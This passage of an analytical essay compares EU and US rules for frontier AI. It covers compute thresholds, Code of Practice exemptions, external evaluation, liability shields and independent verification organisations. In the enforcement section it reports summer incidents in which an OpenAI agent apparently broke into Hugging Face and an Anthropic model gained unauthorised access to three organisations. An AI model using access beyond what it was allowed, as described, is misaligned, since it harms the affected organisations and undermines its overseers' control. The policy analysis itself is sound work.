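Under the guidelines, a company that further trains someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵.

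A company that cannot determine or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it does not. A company that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the full duties, because the presumption extends to the new version.

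The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of extra data takes more computation for a larger model. It expects few companies to reach the limit at present. But computation is a better measure of the effort put into a modification than of its effect. DLA Piper reports that some institutions quickly changed what open models could do by fine-tuning them on fairly small data sets, using far less than a third of the original computation. Removing a model's safeguards takes even less computation, as the debate over SB 1047 had shown. Because the one-third rule is only indicative, the Commission could still treat a company below the limit as a provider, but the company would have had little warning.

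The original developer cannot use the rule to present its own upgrade as a minor modification by someone else. Any changes it makes after the main training run, before or after release, count as part of the same model, and the developer must keep assessing the risks throughout.

### What signing the Code of Practice gives a provider

A provider that cannot rebut the presumption has to comply, and can do so by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting of the code, which has chapters on transparency and copyright, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter,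 and Meta did not sign.

A signatory can demonstrate compliance by following the Code. According to the guidelines, the Commission will then focus on checking that the signatory follows the Code, and may consider the commitments the signatory has fulfilled when setting a fine. A company that does not sign must explain how its own methods satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code point by point. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

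This is weaker than a safe harbour. The Act grants a presumption of conformity to providers that follow harmonised standards, which are formal European technical standards, but not to those that follow the Code. The Code is for use only until such standards exist. In principle, the Commission could therefore find that a company had followed the Code and still broken the Act, although this seems unlikely while the Commission considers the Code adequate.

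### Models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, also lets a signatory skip some required work, mainly outside testing, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The signatory must still assess the risks and report to the AI Office. It compares the models on one systemic risk at a time, so its model might qualify for an exemption on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

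The reference model must either have reached the market before the Code's publication or have gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The signatory must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models, and for other companies' models if the signatory has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters. Competitors seldom share that much about closed models, so most companies will probably use their own earlier models.

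Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. This condition matters most for older models, which may qualify by their release date even if no one has assessed them under the Code.

The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant benchmark. The benchmarks can be quick to run but must be up to date and cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way the harm could occur, or know of differences in the models' abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. It must also allow a safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

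The risk-specific benchmarks correct the main weakness of SB 1047's comparison. In the invented example of models A, B and C, model B passed the SB 1047 comparison but would fail the EU one because its virology score is higher.

Before the Code was final, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to requiring lower or equal scores on all benchmarks and proposed that a majority of relevant categories should be enough. The proposal has some statistical support. If two models are equally good and either is equally likely to score higher on each of ten independent benchmarks, the new model will score lower than the old one on all ten only about once in a thousand comparisons.

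But the submission suggested six categories, including autonomy and advanced software engineering. A model could beat the reference model on those two, which are among the most useful abilities in a cyberattack, and still pass because of its scores on the other four. A margin of error would account for chance differences in scores without letting such a model pass. The final Code kept the requirement for all benchmarks and added the risk-specific ones to the comparison. It also dropped the draft's condition that the new model be derived from the reference model.

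Signatories may also disregard "minor increases" in capability that do not materially increase the risk. This allows scores to rise gradually from model to model, which SB 1047's stricter comparison had ruled out. If each new model scores one point higher than the last, the tenth could score ten points higher than the model that outsiders tested. The wording does not make clear whether a model that skipped outside testing has completed the "full" assessment that a reference model needs. The AI Office could prevent this drift by requiring signatories to compare every new model with one that outsiders have tested.

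If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another suitable one or complete all the work it skipped. California's bill had no such rule for a chain of exemptions. Six months is a long time for a model in public use, although the signatory still has a general duty to keep the risks acceptable.

The Code uses a simpler comparison for security. A signatory does not have to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, since a thief would gain little. The clause names no benchmarks for comparing the models' capabilities.

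### The rules on external evaluation

For any other model with systemic risk, a signatory must run its own tests and also have independent evaluators test the model before release. The chapter defines independent evaluators as those with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. They must have expertise in the risk and experience of testing models. They also need enough computing power, enough time and adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days in most cases.

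A signatory may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and could not find qualified ones. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of a sufficient search. The signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This exception is sensible while there are few qualified evaluators. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that the field is still developing and its methods may be inconsistent. But a signatory could offer too little time or access and then report that nobody suitable had applied. To judge such a claim, the AI Office would need to see the terms of the call and the replies.

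After release, the signatory must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. A "similarly safe or safer" model is exempt from this too, and its provider need not publish a summary of its report. If the comparison was wrong, the people most likely to notice would have little access or information with which to check it.

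### The dispute over the threshold

The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the Code, they accepted that 10²⁵ operations may have been a suitable threshold when only a handful of models exceeded it, but cited estimates that hundreds would do so within a few years. They urged the Commission to use its powers, for example by raising the threshold, creating a fast and reliable way to rebut the presumption, or considering capability-based thresholds.

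The industry submission recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶, preferably before the duties began in August 2025, because the lower figure would cover less capable models than legislators had intended. It also proposed a capability test as an optional alternative. It did not propose relying on benchmarks alone, because they became outdated quickly and had no standard method.

According to the submission itself, a computation threshold can overlook models that achieve large gains with relatively little computation. A threshold ten times higher would overlook more of them, which is a good argument against it. Epoch AI counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations, which also suggests that the industry's figure would have been too high. Although the count is incomplete, three models can have at most three providers, fewer than the chairs expected.

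A low threshold also requires providers of harmless models to prove their case, while a high one requires the Commission to find and designate each dangerous model below it, which takes staff that the chairs thought the AI Office lacked. A low threshold is easier to defend if rebuttals are quick, but Article 52 does not guarantee that they will be.

Early in 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and put off work on the systemic-risk criteria. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ operations within months.

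On 27 July, Article 51 still set the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act to change it by early December. No rebuttal appears to have become public either. Developers may have submitted some without the public knowing, because the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk but does not have to publish the arguments it accepts or rejects.

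### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*,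 gives 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, adds that providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their additional duties. Such requests come before any formal proceedings and do not mean that a company has broken the law.

In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the requests concerned incidents that summer in which an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had judged that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient.

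Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which could exclude a model still in internal testing. But the Commission, in its guidelines, treats a model's life as beginning with the main training run and expects the provider to assess and reduce risks from then on. The notification rule supports the Commission's reading, at least for models that a company intends to release, because a provider may have to notify the Commission, and argue its case, before training begins.

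## Protection in return for published documents or in-house testing

Under the EU's rules, a provider keeps all its duties until the Commission accepts its arguments. Several American laws and bills let a developer earn protection without any official's approval, for example by publishing a safety plan or finding a violation through its own tests. These schemes cost the state very little to run, so their value depends almost entirely on how demanding the conditions are.

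### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February as SB 3444, would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". A model counted as frontier if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations or cost more than $100 million in computing. A critical harm was the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to result either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

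The protection therefore covered fewer cases than the headline figures suggest. If a criminal gang used a model to attack banks and caused $2 billion of damage, the gang's direction of the attack would probably count as meaningful human intervention, and the developer would face ordinary lawsuits.

The threshold in SB 3444 was also odd because it protected developers only when the harm was very large. SB 1047 had treated the prospect of such harm as a reason to impose duties on them. Under SB 3444, a developer whose model helped a terrorist injure 90 people with a chemical weapon would have had no protection, while one whose model helped injure 110 might have owed nothing. A developer in a case near the threshold would therefore have wanted to prove that there were more victims.

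A developer qualified only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In most of American law, a reckless person knows of a serious risk and ignores it, so ordinary carelessness would not have disqualified a developer. The developer also had to publish a safety and security protocol and follow it before releasing the model. At release, it had to publish a transparency report summarising its assessment results and the steps it took to address any risks.

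The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor a model after release, but the developer had to follow the protocol only until release. A developer could have promised to watch for misuse, stopped after a month and kept its protection, unless a court considered this reckless.

No official would have checked either document. The developer could redact trade secrets, proprietary information and anything that might compromise the model's security, without explaining the redactions or giving anyone a full copy. A court would have examined the documents only after a catastrophe. The bill did not specify whether the developer had to prove that it met the conditions or the victims had to prove otherwise. Its phrase "shall not be held liable" suggests immunity from liability rather than from suit.

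### Other ways to qualify under SB 3444

A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference, in capabilities or in the risk of critical harm, between its new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. SB 1047 and the EU's Code of Practice contain similar comparisons, but this clause required no benchmarks. It also didn't require the developer to have found the earlier model safe, so the developer could have compared its new model with one that had done badly. But the clause would have prevented long chains of comparisons, because a model that its developer had not evaluated could not serve as the reference for the next.

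A developer with a similar protocol would also have counted as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, which probably means signing the Code, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already done. Another option was an agreement that gave a federal agency access to the developer's models for evaluation and let it release information about evaluations of publicly released models. The agency did not have to find the models safe. The developer had to certify the agreement to the state's attorney general. A false certification would have violated the Act, but the bill set no penalty.

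These shortcuts had a drafting flaw. A developer that used the EU or federal option was treated as meeting every condition in the subsection, including the one about recklessness. The drafters presumably meant the shortcuts to satisfy only the conditions about publishing, and should have named those paragraphs. As written, a reckless developer could have argued that the shortcuts satisfied the recklessness condition too.

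Developers could also have qualified for protection under the Illinois bill by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. A developer that obeyed California's frontier AI law, SB 53, might therefore have gained protection in Illinois that California does not offer. The Illinois bill would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, and it did not specify whether developers would keep their protection for models they had already released.

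### The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI endorsed SB 3444 in April 2026. A spokesperson told Wired that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, as Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. The company also hoped that state laws would shape a national framework. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The bill would have shielded a merely careless developer from liability after a catastrophe, but "all liability" is an overstatement, because developers would have remained liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct.

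In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the safe harbour. She said OpenAI had been silent on that provision and had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, according to an article from the newsletter Transformer quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026).

The bill's text makes this position hard to understand. SB 3444 did not require developers to publish anything. Publication was only a condition of the safe harbour, so a developer that published nothing would have faced ordinary liability. Removing the safe harbour would have left almost nothing in the bill to support.

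OpenAI and Anthropic both later endorsed SB 315, a stronger Illinois bill that adds outside audits. The Illinois General Assembly's record of the earlier bill, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May without a vote.

### Whether immunity would weaken the incentive to take care

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on stricter liability bills, told Munis that SB 3444 offered near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that the law often holds companies liable regardless of fault when their activities are highly dangerous, a rule known as strict liability. American courts have not settled whether strict liability applies to frontier AI,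 and many claims would probably depend on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

Either rule gives developers a financial reason to be careful. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and a precaution costing $3 million would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $5 million of expected damage, so it is worth taking. The developer's own expected costs depend on the liability rule:

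| Rule | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million | $8 million |
| Negligence | $10 million | $3 million |
| SB 3444's shield | $0 | $3 million |

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the precaution and for any damage that still occurs. Under negligence, it pays only for the precaution, because it was not careless if it took the precaution. With the shield, the developer saves $3 million by skipping the precaution, as long as it did not promise the precaution in its published protocol and a court would not call the omission reckless. It might still act to protect its reputation or to avoid liability for smaller harms, but it would have no legal reason to prevent the largest ones.

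The table assumes that courts make no mistakes and that the developer can pay. A developer with only $200 million has an expected liability of at most $2 million without the precaution, so it would save money by skipping the precaution under all three rules. Existing liability is therefore a weak incentive for small companies that could cause enormous harm. Victims may also struggle to prove that a model, rather than a textbook or a search engine, made the harm possible. These are good reasons to require insurance or precautions, but not to remove the liability that remains.

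A better argument for protection is that liability discourages honest record-keeping. If a developer records that its model might help someone make a nerve agent, a future claimant could use that record as evidence, so the developer may prefer not to test for the risk. Protecting developers that publish such findings would give them more reason to test and to share the results.

SB 3444 would have done this only in part. Its protection did not cover recklessness, and an ignored written warning is some of the best evidence of recklessness. Recklessness would have been harder to prove against a developer that ran few tests, because it would have known less about the danger. A drafter who wants more candour could instead bar claimants from using a safety assessment as evidence but let them prove carelessness in other ways.

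### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in June 2025. It would give developers immunity from civil liability for errors their products make when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use those products to serve clients. It is not limited to frontier models, and it would not protect a developer whose product made the same error when advising a consumer directly.

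Before deployment, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, and then keep both up to date. The model card describes the model's training data, evaluations, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the hidden text it receives before a user's question and the guidance given to people who rate its answers during training. The developer would also have to tell professionals about the product's known limitations and failures, and the areas it is suitable for.

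The redaction rules are much stricter than those in SB 3444. A developer could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and only from the specification, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. But the bill doesn't assign an agency to read the justifications, so the first place a developer would have to defend them is in court.

A developer would lose its immunity if it acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct. It could also lose immunity if it failed to update the documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a significant new way in which the product fails, but only for harm after the deadline that the missing update caused. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that its product misreads drug doses, and publishes nothing. If a doctor relies on a wrong dose on 20 March, the developer is still immune. If the doctor does so on 10 April instead,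 the patient can sue, provided the missing warning caused the injury. The deadline for disclosing a new failure runs from its discovery, so a developer that tests less will have fewer deadlines to meet.

Senator Cynthia Lummis argued that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity" because professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). An injured patient could therefore still sue the doctor, who usually has insurance, whereas the victims of a chemical attack under SB 3444 might have been able to sue only the attacker. However, a doctor can't easily check a model's reasoning, and the developer is better placed to correct an error that affects thousands of patients.

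The bill was supposed to take effect in December 2025, but Congress had not passed it by then. *S. 2081 (119th)*, on the bill tracker PolicySoup, still shows it in committee.

### Texas's defence for violations found by testing

Texas's HB 149 has been in force since January 2026 and covers AI systems of any size. The chapter it added to the state's business code, *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (Texas Legislature, 2025), mostly prohibits acts done with harmful intent, such as deploying a system to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. The chapter does not require developers to test for hazardous capabilities.

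A defendant is not liable if someone else uses its system in a prohibited way. It also has a defence if it discovers its own violation through feedback, through testing (including red-team testing), by following state agencies' guidelines or through an internal review. Only the internal review also requires substantial compliance with a recognised risk framework, such as NIST's profile for generative AI. The law firm Jackson Walker, in *Texas 89th Legislature*, describes compliance with a framework as a defence in itself, but the enacted wording does not support this, because a developer that follows a framework without discovering a violation has no defence under this clause.

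The defence also does not require the developer to fix what it found. Under a separate clause, the attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the developer fixes the violation in that time, documents the repair and makes any necessary changes to its policies. The cases that reach court will therefore mostly involve violations that the developer could not or would not fix. Read literally, the defence would protect a developer that found a violation by red-teaming, ignored the notice and carried on. A judge might resist that result, but would have to add a condition the legislature left out.

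Testing is also poorly suited to discovering a violation that depends on intent. A red team may find that a hiring system rejects more women than men, but under the Texas chapter a difference in outcomes alone does not prove intent. A company that meant to discriminate already knows it did, so the defence makes most sense for a company that learns from testing that an employee deliberately built in the bias.

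Only the attorney general can enforce the chapter, although other state agencies can add sanctions against people they license. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand that the company describe the system, its known limitations and the measures used to evaluate it. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the developer could have fixed, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. The chapter also presumes that everyone used reasonable care, without requiring them to do anything to earn this.

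### What happened to Colorado's defence

Colorado's 2024 AI law had a more demanding version of the same defence. According to IRMI, a publisher of risk and insurance guidance, a developer had to discover a violation, for example through red-teaming or feedback it had encouraged, and cure it. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024), the bill as introduced, also required the developer to have a programme that complied with a recognised risk framework. Under the signed version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a court would presume that a developer had used reasonable care only if it had complied with its duties under the law and with the attorney general's rules.

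No developer ever used the defence. The Colorado General Assembly postponed the law until 30 June 2026, then replaced it before that date with *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new law applies from January 2027 and focuses on telling people when an automated system influences an important decision about them and letting them ask for a human review.

Colorado's new law contains no affirmative defences. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon argues in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* that this matters less than it seems because the new duties are clearer, which is persuasive for most of the duties. Under the old law, a developer could take considerable care and still not know whether a court would find it reasonable, so it had good reason to want a defence based on testing. Under the new law, a company can easily check whether it has sent a required notice. Until 2030, it also has 60 days to cure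 a violation before the attorney general can seek civil penalties, though the attorney general can immediately ask a court to stop the violation.

### Whether publication shows anything about quality

SB 3444 required the protocol to cover seven subjects, including testing, danger thresholds, safeguards and security, but only in "a high-level summary". The bill set no minimum for the number of questions, the skill of the testers or the height of the threshold, so even a very weak protocol would arguably have satisfied it. In one hypothetical protocol, two employees ask the model ten questions about each type of weapon, and no outsiders take part. The model crosses the danger threshold only if it produces a complete and working design, in which case managers may consider further action. The protocol's only other contents are a few sentences on security, safeguards, monitoring and when to test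 again.

The duty to follow the protocol might even have made protocols worse, because companies' lawyers would have recommended vaguer promises. A developer that promised 200 hours of expert testing and stopped at 180 would have risked its protection, while one that promised "appropriate testing" and did ten hours could have claimed to have complied.

The RISE Act at least addresses quality, requiring a model card to be as rigorous as those of "industry peers", or more so. But the bill does not specify which peers count or who compares them. Few developers would qualify if they had to match the best peers, while matching the typical peer would be a low standard if the industry's model cards were generally poor.

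California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, instead prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law has a narrow exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

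Suppose a developer announces that its model gives no significant help with biological weapons, and an outside tester later shows that it does. The exception protects the developer if it relied on sound tests that missed the problem, but not if it ignored warnings from its own staff that the tests were too easy, even if it sincerely believed the announcement. The exception covers only the statement, so it does not excuse a failure to publish the required documents or provide a defence if someone uses the model to cause harm.

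This gives SB 53 a check that SB 3444 lacked, since the Illinois bill prohibited false statements only in the certificate about a federal agreement and set no penalty for them. But the check does not cover poor testing that is reported accurately. A developer that truthfully reports that two employees spent an afternoon on the model and found nothing has not misled anyone.

Publication can still improve testing indirectly. Outside experts can criticise a weak protocol, customers can compare companies, and a court can see that a developer released a model that had crossed the developer's own danger threshold. They need enough detail to judge the work, which high-level summaries with unexplained redactions may not provide. A legislator who wants to give protection in return for documents should therefore set minimum tests and require developers to keep following their protocols after release.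 Developers should also have to submit the full documents to someone with the expertise and authority to reject them.

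## Protection in return for outside verification

Few regulators employ anyone who can judge a frontier model's safety tests. A government can instead license or designate private bodies to assess AI developers or their models, and oversee those bodies' work. American bills usually call such a body an independent verification organisation (IVO). California first planned to protect developers from lawsuits if such a body had certified their models. A federal bill would instead require the largest developers to hire an IVO, and would protect the IVO.

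### Regulatory markets

The idea comes largely from Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who first circulated it in 2019. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that legislatures cannot turn broad aims into technical requirements quickly enough, but that if legislatures leave the requirements to industry, private companies make choices that belong to elected governments.

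In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a low rate of fraudulent bank transactions. It then licenses private regulators and audits them against that outcome. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one, so the regulators compete to find better methods.

Outside verification works best when the government can measure the outcome. Banks handle so many transactions that the government would soon notice a poor private regulator, but AI catastrophes should be rare. Suppose a carefully verified model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a carelessly verified one has a 2% chance. If each verifier oversees five models for five years, the careful verifier has a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of a clean record and the careless one has a 60% chance (0.98²⁵). A government that waits for disasters will usually be unable to tell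 them apart, so it would also need to study near misses and repeat some of the verifiers' tests.

Under Hadfield and Clark's model, companies must buy the service. If a legislature makes verification voluntary, it has to give developers another reason to pay for it. California first offered them protection in court.

### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney amended his California bill, SB 813, so that the attorney general would designate private bodies for three-year terms to certify AI models and applications. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), certification would give an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage if the certificate was in force when the injury happened. The law firm Pillsbury notes an exception for intentional misconduct.

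*SB 813* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing that April, calls this protection "civil immunity". Strictly speaking, it was a defence that the developer had to prove, but producing the certificate would have been enough to prove it, even if there was evidence that the developer had been careless.

The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to none on condition that it be amended. Two days later, on 1 May, a new version replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had used reasonable care. A claimant could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption".

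The presumption was much weaker protection than the version five weeks earlier, under which a certificate would have defeated most claims outright. It would have added very little in a negligence case, because the claimant already has to prove that the developer was careless. A claimant with enough evidence to do that could also have overcome the presumption, and one without it would have lost anyway. Nor would the presumption have helped against a strict liability claim, where the developer's care is irrelevant.

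The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back on 23 May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) reports that the committee had warned that the presumption might make court cases more complex and expensive. In January 2026, McNerney amended the bill to remove the presumption, and the Senate passed the bill that month. He probably gave up the protection to revive the bill, since the legislature had objected first to the presumption's breadth and then to its cost. The bill's opponents also included the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people.

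Removing the protection did not satisfy the technology industry. The trade association TechNet complained in January that the new framework "lacks clear incentives".

### What the signed law gives developers

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The chaptered text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives developers no immunity, affirmative defence or presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can therefore use an audit as evidence of care, and the claimant can argue that the audit was superficial or out of date.

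The law does not require the auditor to be a designated IVO for this purpose. A developer could hire any auditor that followed a suitable standard and gain the same benefit in court, so it has little legal reason to pay more for an IVO. It is also unclear which standards count. An earlier version would have had a state commission write safety standards, but the signed law only tells the Government Operations Agency to identify existing standards while it develops criteria for choosing IVOs.

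Legislators also narrowed the definition of an audit in August. It originally covered whether an AI system met the minimum safety and security requirements of state law, but the final wording covers the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with that law. A company with a sound procedure for approving releases could pass such an audit even if nobody had tried to make the model do harm.

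The signed law also ties an IVO's licence less closely to its results than the 2025 text did. Under the 2025 text, the attorney general could revoke a designation if a certified model caused significant harm or if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete. The signed law requires the agency to consider matters such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity, but not significant harm from a certified model or obsolete methods. The agency could still add those two grounds when it writes its procedures.

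It has until January 2028 to do so, and the law will probably take effect in January 2027. California therefore has no designated IVOs as of December 2026, and SB 813 will never require developers to hire one because the scheme is voluntary. GovBuddy's summary of the law still describes the state commission that legislators removed in August, so the statute is a more reliable source.

### The auditor registry and the Illinois audits

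McNerney designed SB 813 to work with AB 1405, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The registry identifies who may conduct an audit but gives developers no protection for passing one. The June version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law, but the final version dropped that condition.

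Illinois legislators chose compulsory audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, says Illinois's SB 315 applies to large-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must hire an outside auditor every year and give that auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor reports any material departures from the law's requirements, assesses the developer's internal controls, explains its own methods and conflicts of interest, and signs the report, and the developer publishes a summary. The legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and Governor Pritzker signalled that he would sign it.

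These audits assess compliance, so they would catch a developer that tested less than its safety framework promised. The auditor's main task would not include judging whether the promised testing was enough.

### Who would need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act

A proposal in Congress addresses this gap. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to the Assembly committee, the draft would have required large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year to verify their compliance and assess whether their safety measures were adequate. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed and disciplined the IVOs.

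The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, gives the licensing power to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and divides them into three tiers by their finances over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Required outside check |
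|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Compliance audit and a licensed IVO |

A developer must pass both financial thresholds to enter a higher tier. A company could therefore spend $20 billion on training, sell almost nothing and remain in the lowest tier. This leaves a serious gap, because the bill otherwise requires IVOs to assess the risks of models that developers use only internally. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

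The compliance audit closely resembles the Illinois one. The IVO decides whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk covers certain kinds of incident that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

That standard could permit large risks. A model expected to bring $50 billion of benefits could pass despite a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, because the expected damage is only $20 billion. Two competent IVOs could also reach opposite conclusions if one counted every customer's gains and the other counted only the gains that a safer model could not provide. A legislator who wants consistent decisions would do better to set a maximum acceptable risk for each type of harm.

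### Getting and losing a licence

To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan describing its proposed benchmarks, metrics, technologies and methods. The plan would also have to explain how the applicant would:

- keep those methods up to date as models and companies change
- recommend corrective action and check that the developer had taken it
- use any subcontractors, and what qualifications its staff and theirs would have.

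The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. The bill names no benchmark, so methods can improve without new legislation, but much of the scheme's rigour would depend on whether the Under Secretary's staff could recognise a weak plan.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or breached its other duties. An IVO would also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. This rule is useful because a benchmark can stop being informative within months. But if several IVOs relied on the same benchmark, they could all lose their licences at the same time and leave developers with nobody to hire. The bill would be more workable if it gave an IVO a short period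 to replace an obsolete method.

Finally, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level of safety. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's inaction, rather than any deficiency in its own work, had caused the failure.

This comes close to judging verifiers by results, but it could discourage honesty. Suppose an IVO clears a model in January and discovers in April that its test missed a hazardous capability. It must report the mistake, but the report is evidence that its January assessment was flawed. An IVO that expects to lose its licence has a reason to persuade itself that the April result is inconclusive. The bill could reduce this temptation by protecting the licences of IVOs that made a reasonable mistake and corrected it promptly.

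### Reports and the 72-hour referral

An IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate.

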